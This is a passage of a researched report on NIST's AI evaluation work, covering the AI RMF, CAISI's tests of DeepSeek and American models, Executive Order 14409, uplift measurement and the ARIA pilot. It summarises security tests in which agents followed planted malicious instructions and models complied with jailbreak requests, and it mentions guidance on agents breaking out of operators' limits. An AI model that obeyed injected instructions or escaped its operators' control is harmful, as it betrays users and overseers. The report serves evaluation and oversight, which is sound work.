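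Certification might not solve the buyer's problem. A certificate under that standard covers how a company manages AI, so the hospital could have bought its tool from a certified vendor and still found the nine-point gap. Audits are also a greater burden for small firms, and the vendor may change the tool soon after one. The hospital would learn more from a test report with error rates for each group. It can demand one before signing a contract, but a job applicant lacks that bargaining power. NIST encourages organisations to share information with the people their systems affect, but an organisation that refuses can still use the rest of the framework.

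The most serious gap is the lack of evidence that adopting the AI RMF reduces harm. In 2023 NIST left evaluations of its effectiveness to future work and encouraged organisations to carry out their own. Most of the benefits it expected were better procedures, such as clearer documentation and more testing. An employer could make all these improvements and still unfairly reject qualified applicants. Etemad's adaptation of the framework for Canada has 57 controls, but he demonstrates it only on three illustrative scenarios, including one about hiring. The scenarios show how an organisation might apply the controls but don't test whether doing so reduces discrimination.

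Comparing adopters with other companies would not show whether the framework helps, because careful companies are probably more likely to adopt it. A large employer could learn more by introducing the same practices at randomly chosen branches first, then comparing how often those branches and the others wrongly rejected qualified applicants. The framework's flexibility makes wider studies harder, since two companies that report using it may have almost no practices in common.

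Although such studies are lacking, some of the framework's steps could plausibly prevent harm. The hospital learned about the penalty for employment gaps only because it measured false negatives separately for men and women. The tool would have passed a check of selection rates alone. A voluntary framework is also easier to change than a statute, and NIST released the Generative AI Profile only 18 months after the AI RMF. NIST expects to complete a formal review of the framework by 2028. Unless somebody measures the results of adoption before then, the reviewers will have to rely mainly on users' accounts of what has helped.

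## 2023 to 2026: government tests of the most capable models

The AI RMF leaves testing to the organisations that build or use AI. Since 2024 NIST has also tested the most capable models itself, often before their developers release them. It mainly tests what a model could help somebody do, such as break into a computer network.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required the developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. It also required NIST to write guidelines for evaluating AI and for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. In November, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to do much of this work. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute's leadership team, she said the institute would develop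 guidelines, work with civil society and business, and cooperate with allies, according to the department.

The institute could not demand access to models, so it negotiated with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public reports or cover other leading developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

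The institute nevertheless published its first results that year, jointly with its British counterpart. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December, mainly on biology, hacking and software development. On 40 publicly available hacking exercises, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best of the earlier models solved 35 per cent. The difference was only four exercises, which is weak evidence that o1 was better at hacking.

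The institute survived when Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. But in February, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration had included it in mass firings of recently hired staff. Its employees had not been invited to an international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

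In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes him as promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI would ensure that commercial AI met national security standards, but it would also "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, which gave it a duty to help the industry whose products it tests.

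### The evaluation of DeepSeek's models

CAISI published its best-known evaluation, of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for federal evaluations of foreign AI.

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results under performance, cost, security and adoption.

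CAISI measured performance by giving the models tasks with checkable answers and counting how many each model solved. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

CAISI found that one of the American models cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. This surprised many people, because DeepSeek was known for low prices. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If a model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 60,000 on a task, the task costs 6 cents. With a model that costs $2 per million tokens but uses only 20,000, the same task costs 4 cents. Developers change their prices often,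 so this result went out of date faster than the others.

CAISI tested the models' security against hijacking and jailbreaking. In the hijacking test, it gave AI agents ordinary work in a simulated environment that also contained malicious instructions from a third party, and counted how often the agents followed them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed the malicious instructions 12 times as often as agents built on the leading American models. In the jailbreaking test, CAISI made plainly malicious requests using a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of these requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

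The jailbreaking result is easier to interpret because it includes both rates, while the other result gives only a twelvefold difference. That could mean 6 per cent against 0.5, or 60 against 5, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would want to know which. Both tests measured the models without the extra protections a customer might add.

CAISI also asked the models about politically sensitive subjects and checked whether the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. This is useful to anyone who plans to build a news or education service on DeepSeek. But the testers had to decide which claims to include and which answers counted as repeating them. They also looked for only one government's claims, so a model that repeated false claims from the US government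 would not have scored worse.

This slant, which people might call "bias", is different from the error rates measured in NIST's face recognition tests. A model could describe Chinese history accurately and still give women's job applications lower scores than men's. A tester could check for this by submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the scores.

Readers have some reason to be wary when an American agency that promotes American AI finds the foreign competition worse in every respect. The best answer is that outsiders could check much of the work. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and other researchers could run the public benchmarks themselves.

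### Later public evaluations

In spring 2026, CAISI evaluated another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model so far but put it about eight months behind the leading American ones. The table gives the scores on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
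| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |

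On the two software benchmarks, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but by 34 points on PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private. One explanation is that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on material from the public test. Another is that PortBench is harder and so separates the models better. The hacking scores give some support to the second explanation, since V4 Pro also trailed by 39 points on that benchmark, which is not one of the two that CAISI described as held out. The mathematics tests hardly separate the models because every score is at least 90 per cent.

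A buyer who saw only the scores on the public software benchmark and the mathematics tests would have thought the Chinese model was nearly equal to the best American one. This is a good reason to have a government tester that writes its own questions.

CAISI expanded its partnerships in May 2026 by signing testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, evaluate AI models before agencies use them.

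In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. It also reports that in May the Commerce Department deleted the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

### Executive Order 14409

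On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a new process for testing advanced models and gave the leading parts to other agencies. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has four steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
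2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

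The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Participation is voluntary, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to design the benchmarks and the framework. They had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, among others. The NSA's director must consult others before deciding whether a model is covered, but NIST is not among them, so it has no guaranteed say in that decision.

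The order defines a covered model only by its hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing dangerous chemicals might fall outside the process. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

### Restrictions on publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government, according to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026). The *Journal*'s sources said some officials believed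 the order was giving a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The pause was not complete. NIST later listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In October, NIST's CAISI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives developers ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break out of the limits their operators set. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The document contains no test results for any company's model.

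The White House announced in August that the new framework was complete but planned to show the text only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But Cairncross's office then refused to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that autumn.

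Officials had good reason to be cautious. According to the *Journal*, they feared people would use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. If a report said that a model was good at finding flaws in hospital software, hospitals would learn of the danger, but criminals would also learn which model to try, perhaps before anyone had fixed the flaws. Test questions also stop being useful once developers can train on them. Companies may show testers more of an unreleased model if they trust the testers to keep what they learn confidential.

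These reasons apply to some information much more than to the rest. NIST withheld the photographs in its face recognition tests but published the method and each algorithm's error rates. CAISI could similarly keep its hacking exercises and any unrepaired flaws secret, while publishing the number of exercises, the scoring rules and, after a delay, the scores. Attackers seem less likely to benefit from knowing which companies take part or how the government chooses trusted partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to secrecy about both. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that the government might be giving the companies inside the process a head start.

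Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to find. Readers of NIST's early reports on speech recognition could see that the testers had chosen their sentences badly, because the reports described how they chose them. If the NSA's exercises are badly chosen, only people with access to them can notice, and the error could set the threshold for covered models too high or too low.

In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026) accepted the security concerns and welcomed the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. His argument applies equally to American models, because their customers also need to know how easily somebody could hijack the models.

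In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it was satisfied that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Those testers might have provided a second opinion without making anything public.

CAISI's independence has also come into question. In the spring, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the centre, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI's staff had been answering informally to a White House office, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*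 (2026). Critics in the story feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Nobody has shown that officials changed a result. But an outsider would need published methods and scores to check, and the agreements with developers did not guarantee their publication even before June.

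### Measuring uplift

Many fears about advanced models concern "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do. On 24 November 2026 CAISI published Special Publication 2400-801, a draft on how to measure uplift, and asked for comments by 22 February 2027. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

A benchmark cannot measure uplift by itself, but DualChem, published in October, covers a closely related subject. Scale AI developed it with CAISI under a research agreement from February 2025, and CAISI chose chemistry as the field. The benchmark consists of 600 questions whose answers could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Experts selected the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them, and Scale kept them private.

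Scale tried the benchmark on about 30 models. They typically answered half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

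These results cover only the models' answers, not what a novice could do with them. A correct answer does not make someone more capable if they could have found it in a textbook or cannot carry out the instructions. Scale sells testing services and hopes to build similar benchmarks for the government in other fields, so it benefits if people see these benchmarks as useful.

Measuring uplift directly requires people. In the simplest design, researchers assign volunteers at random to do a task with or without the model, then subtract one success rate from the other:

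Uplift = P(success | with the model) − P(success | without the model)

Suppose 200 people who have never programmed each have two hours to build a working web page. Half can use a language model, and the other half can use only a search engine. If 60 people in the first group succeed and 45 in the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points, so the model probably helps, but the effect could be small or large.

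The answer also depends on choices researchers make beforehand. The uplift would be larger if the second group had no search engine, and smaller if it had last year's model. Professional programmers would show no uplift because nearly all would succeed either way. Volunteers who had practised with the model might get more out of it than beginners, which matters if the worry is determined people with months to prepare.

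The largest difficulty is that researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon. They have to substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills, then argue that success at it predicts success at making a weapon. An employer who uses supervisors' ratings to represent ability also relies on a substitute, but can compare the ratings with how people later perform. Studies with people also take long enough that developers may have replaced the model before the results are ready.

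The same design could show whether a model helps some groups less than others, a concern in NIST's Generative AI Profile. Researchers would calculate the uplift separately for, for example, native English speakers and everyone else. CAISI's prominent published work has concentrated on hacking, science, software and Chinese political claims, and Order 14409 does not mention discrimination. Federal policy on bias was also changing in these years. A study of group differences would also be expensive because it would need more volunteers. With 200 volunteers, half of them native speakers in each condition, the margin of error for the difference in uplift between the two language groups would be about 27 points, twice the margin for the uplift itself. Halving the 27-point margin would take 800 volunteers.

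## 2024 to 2026: testing AI applications with people in the ARIA programme

NIST has also tested what happens when people talk to an AI application, in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. An application is the product a person uses, including the underlying model and the developer's instructions, filters and links to other software. NIST described the first trial in its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (May 2024), ran the trial that autumn and reported on it in November 2025.

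### What a benchmark score leaves out

Suppose a meal-planning chatbot correctly answers 98 per cent of the questions in a nutrition benchmark. A user mentions a nut allergy, discusses main courses for ten minutes and then asks for a dessert. If each benchmark question stands alone, the score does not measure whether the chatbot will remember the allergy or whether the user would notice ground almonds in the recipe.

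In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) treat a system's output as only the first step in a chain of events. To learn whether the system does harm, a tester must also find out who sees the output, how they understand it, what they do next and what happens as a result. An accurate system can still cause harm at a later step, and users may prevent harm by spotting a wrong answer.

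Other kinds of evidence have gaps too. Companies record how customers use their products but seldom release the records for research. Incident reports describe real failures but usually give too little detail about how they happened or whom they affected. Red teamers try to make a system fail, so their results do not show how often ordinary users have problems or how much the system helps them. NIST therefore combined red teaming with scripted tests and ordinary use. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out that NIST does not certify the applications it tests.

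### Three scenarios and three levels of testing

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. NIST tested the applications in three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the user wants | Main failure | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
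| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without learning the plot in advance | Revealing a plot twist | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Recipes that suit a diet or preference | Including a prohibited ingredient | Poor personalisation, including harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Help with planning a trip | Inventing a place or a route | False statements made with confidence |

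In ARIA, a guardrail is a rule about what an application may and may not tell the user. An application violates it by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. If withholding permitted content didn't count as a violation, a chatbot that refused every question about television would get a perfect score for avoiding spoilers.

In model testing, a single engineer usually ran a short script. In the Meal Planner script, the engineer asks for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then changes the request to suit a vegetarian, someone with nut allergies and someone with coeliac disease.

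In red teaming, people tried to break the guardrails, for example by getting the travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Any adult living in the United States could enrol online, and 457 did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

In field testing, people used the applications as they ordinarily would, choosing their own series, diet or trip and chatting until they had what they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire. NIST designed a common interface that hid which application a tester was using, so that a well-known name could not influence the answers.

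Annotators judged 508 dialogues from the pilot. The example scores NIST has published are based on fewer people than enrolled. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and annotations of 196 sessions. It probably has fewer sessions because it covers only three pairings of an application with a scenario.

### Judging the dialogues

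ARIA's annotators had to pass a quality test before they started. They used reference material, such as facts about a show's plot, to decide whether an application had violated a guardrail. NIST did not tell them which level of testing a dialogue came from, although a red teamer's tricks could make it obvious.

NIST planned to have several annotators judge each dialogue and discuss their disagreements. If they could not agree, NIST would keep the conflicting answers instead of taking a majority vote. This preserves useful information, because two careful people may reasonably disagree about whether a vague hint counts as a spoiler. Senior annotators would also check a sample.

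Seven annotators took part, and four of them judged guardrail violations. NIST (2025) counts 964 judgements on that question before calibration, the stage at which annotators work through discrepancies. The answer was "yes" in 185 cases and "no" in 445. The other 334 judgements, more than a third, gave no verdict. Annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of these, and in the remaining 223 their answer to an earlier question had ruled this one out.

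After calibration, there were 49 "yes" and 218 "no" decisions, so violations made up 18 per cent of the definite answers, compared with 29 per cent before calibration. The fall does not prove that annotators changed their minds, because the first set includes repeated judgements of the same dialogues and the second is much smaller. Neither percentage estimates how often ordinary users would encounter a violation, because red teamers were trying to cause one in some of the dialogues.

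These totals also do not reveal how often two annotators agreed about the same dialogue. A simple percentage of agreement could mislead, because people sometimes agree by chance. Two annotators who each said "yes" 29 per cent of the time at random would agree on about 58 per cent of dialogues. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

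If the annotators agreed on 80 per cent of dialogues, kappa would be about 0.52, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Readers need such a figure to know how much of a score reflects the application rather than the choice of annotators.

NIST had planned to have all 508 dialogues annotated for their usefulness to the user, but the annotators made only 391 such annotations, so at least 117 dialogues had none.

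### From questionnaires to one score

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaire answers in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Contextual robustness is an application's ability to keep working across varied real-world circumstances and user expectations. The pilot measured only one part of this, the risk that an application would not be valid and reliable.

The index is a measurement tree. The individual answers are its leaves, and each node above them summarises the nodes below it using a rule the designers chose. Every value is between 0 and 10, and higher values indicate more risk.

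Application B, an open-source model in the TV Spoilers scenario, shows how this works for field testing:

1. NIST converts each answer to the common scale. Testers rated helpfulness from 1 to 7, for instance, and the published scores fit a conversion in which 7 becomes 0, 4 becomes 5 and 1 becomes 10.
2. It takes the median, or middle, answer to each question. The results are 5.00 for unhelpfulness, 1.67 for inaccuracy, 5.00 for incompleteness, 5.00 for dissatisfaction and 0 for spoilers.
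3. It takes the median of those five numbers, 5.00, as the score for user perception. A separate branch averages the annotators' scores to give 3.58.
4. It averages the two branches: (5.00 + 3.58) / 2 = 4.29.
5. It compares this with the scores for model testing (2.29) and red teaming (3.55) and takes the highest. The application's top score is therefore 4.29.

The top score is the average risk rating from the level of testing with the worst result. It is not a probability, so 4.29 does not mean that 43 per cent of conversations go wrong. The scale also has no unit of harm, so an application that scores 6 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 3.

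The lower branches are more informative. Application B's field testers gave it the best possible score for avoiding spoilers, but annotators of the field-test dialogues gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations, a difference that a user survey alone would not have shown. Someone who has not watched a series may not recognise a spoiler, and the annotators also counted cases where the application withheld harmless information.

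### How the rules change the result

The same data can produce different scores depending on how the designers choose to combine the numbers. The table shows the top score for each of the three published examples under NIST's rule, which takes the maximum, and under an ordinary mean.

| | A: Pathfinder | B: TV Spoilers | C: Meal Planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
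| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Top score, using the maximum | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Top score, using the mean | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Using the maximum prevents good results at one level from hiding bad results at another. Its disadvantage is that the level with the least data is the most likely to have an extreme score by chance, and if that score is high, it determines the total.

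Application C may be an example. Greenberg and colleagues note that its high score came from small samples in model testing. They suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators noticed, that the model may perform poorly on isolated scripted prompts, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. The script gives some support to the last two explanations, because one prompt, about whether the ingredients should include cheese, makes little sense unless the application has access to the previous recipe.

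Rules lower in the tree also affect the score at the top. If NIST had used the mean of Application B's five questionnaire scores instead of the median, user perception would have been 3.33 and field testing 3.46. Red teaming would then have been the worst level, and the top score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.55.

NIST gave the branches equal weights. With a weighted mean, the designers multiply each score by its weight, add the results and divide by the sum of the weights. If annotators counted three times as much as users, Application B's field-test score would be:

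(3 × 3.58 + 1 × 5.00) / (3 + 1) ≈ 3.9

If users counted three times as much, it would be about 4.6. There is a case for either choice, because annotators know the plot and users know whether the answer helped them.

Giving the questions equal weight is also a choice. In Application C's field tests, annotators' scores averaged 7.42 for superfluous or irrelevant content and 2.50 for guardrail violations. Both count equally towards the overall score, although a rambling recipe is much less serious than one that contains an allergen. Leaving out the question about superfluous content would lower the annotators' overall score from 3.56 to 2.92.

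Greenberg and colleagues define a stricter way to compare two trees of the same design, in which one has lower risk than the other only if it scores no higher at any node. Even if the results for B and C had come from the same scenario, neither application would rank above the other, because B did better in model testing and C did better in field testing. A buyer would have to decide which result matters more.

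### The limits of the pilot

NIST warns against comparing the three applications' scores because each application performed a different task. It also published the scores without margins of error, and leaves measuring uncertainty and carrying it up the tree to future work. If Application B's user score were accurate to within 2 points and its annotator score to within 1, and those errors were independent, the field-test score would be accurate to within about 1.1 points, giving a range of 3.2 to 5.4. The red-teaming score of 3.55 is inside that range, so the tester could not be sure which level was worse.

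NIST plans to explore other weights and to change when it decides which questions count towards a score. In the pilot, it matched questions to the quality being measured only after testing. This was reasonable for a first attempt, but designers who choose questions after seeing the answers can influence the result, even unintentionally. NIST says it can make this decision during the design phase of future evaluations.

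The agency also wants to test a wider range of contexts. The pilot used text chatbots and everyday tasks. Field testers were instructed to imagine that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, and they reported on a questionnaire how likely they were to cook the meal. The test therefore recorded what they said they would do, but not whether anybody cooked the meal or became ill.

The stand-in scenarios also need testing. NIST has long used general tasks in place of sensitive ones, as in its speaker recognition tests since 1996, which use telephone conversations instead of calls to a bank. Recognising a voice requires much the same skill in both settings, but a model's ability to keep a secret may depend on what the secret is. A developer may have trained a model extensively to refuse requests for dangerous chemistry and hardly at all to protect the ending of a television series, so how well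 it withholds spoilers could be a poor guide to the greater risk. Schwartz and colleagues said that NIST would examine in each series of evaluations how well the scenarios represented the real risks.

Outside researchers could help answer this if they had the conversations. NIST planned to release anonymised dialogues after each series, but as of June 2026, the resources on its *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page did not include them.

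### What the pilot measured about bias

The Meal Planner scenario came closest to a test of bias. A chatbot that recommends cheese to someone who has said they cannot eat dairy is personalising poorly, but this is evidence of bias between groups only if the chatbot ignores some groups' needs more often than others'. The Pathfinder script also included questions about how to adapt a journey for a friend in a wheelchair and whether any attractions in Baltimore held sensory days. These prompts show whether an application can help disabled travellers with two particular requests, but they do not compare the service that disabled and non-disabled users receive.

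In its 2024 design, NIST planned to cover four dimensions of risk in the pilot, giving fairness and the management of harmful bias as an example, and proposed statistical tests for differences between groups. But the published trees cover only validity and reliability. The questionnaires after each task covered accuracy, trust and satisfaction, but not the tester's sex, race, age or disability.

Nineteen field testers would have been too few for such a comparison anyway. NIST would have needed about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 20 and 30 per cent.

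Red teams can look for bias with fewer people because they search for it deliberately. Kennedy and colleagues describe an exercise in late 2024 in which Singapore's media regulator and the non-profit group Humane Intelligence examined linguistic and cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Speakers of a language can recognise a stereotype that an English-speaking developer would overlook. Such exercises show which failures are possible and can supply material for benchmarks, but measuring how often ordinary users encounter those failures would require a separate study.

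### The unpublished red-teaming report

Humane Intelligence also organised the public red teaming for ARIA. It then drew on the 30 highest-scoring participants for a second exercise, held in person at an information security conference from 24 to 26 October 2024. A US government body, which Kennedy and colleagues do not name, helped run the second exercise.

Four organisations submitted models or applications, some of which generated video or answered questions about documents. Participants worked in two teams and attacked office software that used generative AI, looking for failures in six categories of risk. A second purpose of the exercise was to find out whether NIST's Generative AI Profile was useful for planning this kind of test.

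The participants wrote a report on the weaknesses they had found and the methods they had used, but it was never published. One of them described this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short note on a Williams College website, and added that *Wired* had covered the exercise that August. The note says "it was January 2025" without explaining why the date mattered. The presidency changed hands that month, shortly before new federal policy altered NIST's work on bias. The timing is consistent with a political decision to withhold the report, but the note contains no direct evidence of one.

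The report could have supplied some evidence of how well the Profile works in practice. NIST could have revised any categories the red teamers found too vague to use, and other developers could have checked their own software for the weaknesses the exercise found. Kennedy and colleagues argue that exercises like this produce meaningful results and could work in other countries. Their paper describes how the organisers ran this one but gives no failure rates. Including them would make the argument stronger, particularly because several of the paper's authors belong to Humane Intelligence.

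### Plans for testing in real settings

On 18 September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Theodore Jensen, Mark Przybocki and colleagues. It outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application, whereas the TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 covers evaluation more generally. A bank could adapt ARIA's approach by replacing television spoilers with invented customer records and asking employees to use a chatbot for their normal work.

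Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research that future versions of ARIA would let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. That would make a score more relevant to the organisation using it but harder to compare with other organisations' scores. Two banks could test the same chatbot, get identical answers and report different scores because they chose different weights. Publishing the whole tree and the weights would let readers recalculate either score.

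*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), by Choong, Greene and colleagues, describes a way to write realistic tasks for tests. Experts first fill in a worksheet with six elements: the use of the AI system, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected effects, and the measures of success. A language model then expands each use into detailed scenarios, and people review its work at three stages. The researchers produced 107 scenarios from six uses in financial services, including writing credit memos and reporting suspicious transactions.

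This method addresses the pilot's narrow range of contexts. The scenarios may still not represent what happens at a bank, because experts may describe how colleagues should use a system instead of how they do. The researchers intend to use the scenarios in future tests with people, which could expose such differences.

Others have proposed observing people for longer. *Reality Check* (2025), by Reva Schwartz, Rumman Chowdhury and others, describes field testing as observation over several sessions, so that researchers can see how people adapt to a system. For example, someone who checks every answer in the first week may have stopped checking by the tenth, and researchers who observed only one conversation would miss the change.

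Schwartz and Waters (2026), who both worked on ARIA's design, present a plan for doing this on a large scale in *Real-World AI Evaluation*. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, based at Virginia State University, would recruit large remote panels to try commercial systems and describe how they used, repurposed or abandoned them. It would turn these accounts into regular indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which generative AI expanded employees' jobs and made their work more fragmented, an effect that a test of the model's answers would have missed.

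Sponsoring organisations would support the trials, and their funding could pay for far more testers than ARIA's pilot had. However, sponsors might have an interest in which systems the forum tests and which results it emphasises. NIST's older practice of fixing the method in advance and publishing every participant's results would reduce that risk. Remote panels are also limited because people doing set tasks at home do not face a manager's deadline or a waiting customer. An employer would still have to study its own staff to learn whether they check a chatbot's advice when they are busy.

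## 2025 to 2026: new federal policy on bias and the framework's revision

In 2025 the Trump administration began using "bias" in AI mainly to mean political slant in what a model writes. NIST had mostly used the word for systematic errors and for unequal results between groups of people. The administration also set out to end enforcement of disparate impact rules and told NIST to revise the AI RMF.

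### From the January order to the order on disparate impact

Three days after rescinding Biden's order on AI, Trump issued Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). He called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" but defined neither phrase. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI, as far as the law allowed. The review covered NIST's Generative AI Profile but not the AI RMF or Special Publication 1270, which both predate Biden's order.

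In March NIST sent new research terms to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that work with it on measurement. According to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), which relied on a report in *Wired*, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that the earlier terms had encouraged technical work on discrimination by gender, race, age and economic status. It also says that NIST told scientists to remove the three phrases from their objectives, which is a stronger claim than Smith's. Neither account describes a ban on studying discrimination.

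The new terms worried some researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the administration's policy a "witch hunt in academia", according to Biometric Update. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, asked how Republican priorities might shape AI research at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. They had 45 days to review pending cases and 90 days to review existing consent judgments and injunctions. The attorney general had to begin repealing disparate impact regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which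 prohibits discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and look for grounds to challenge state laws.

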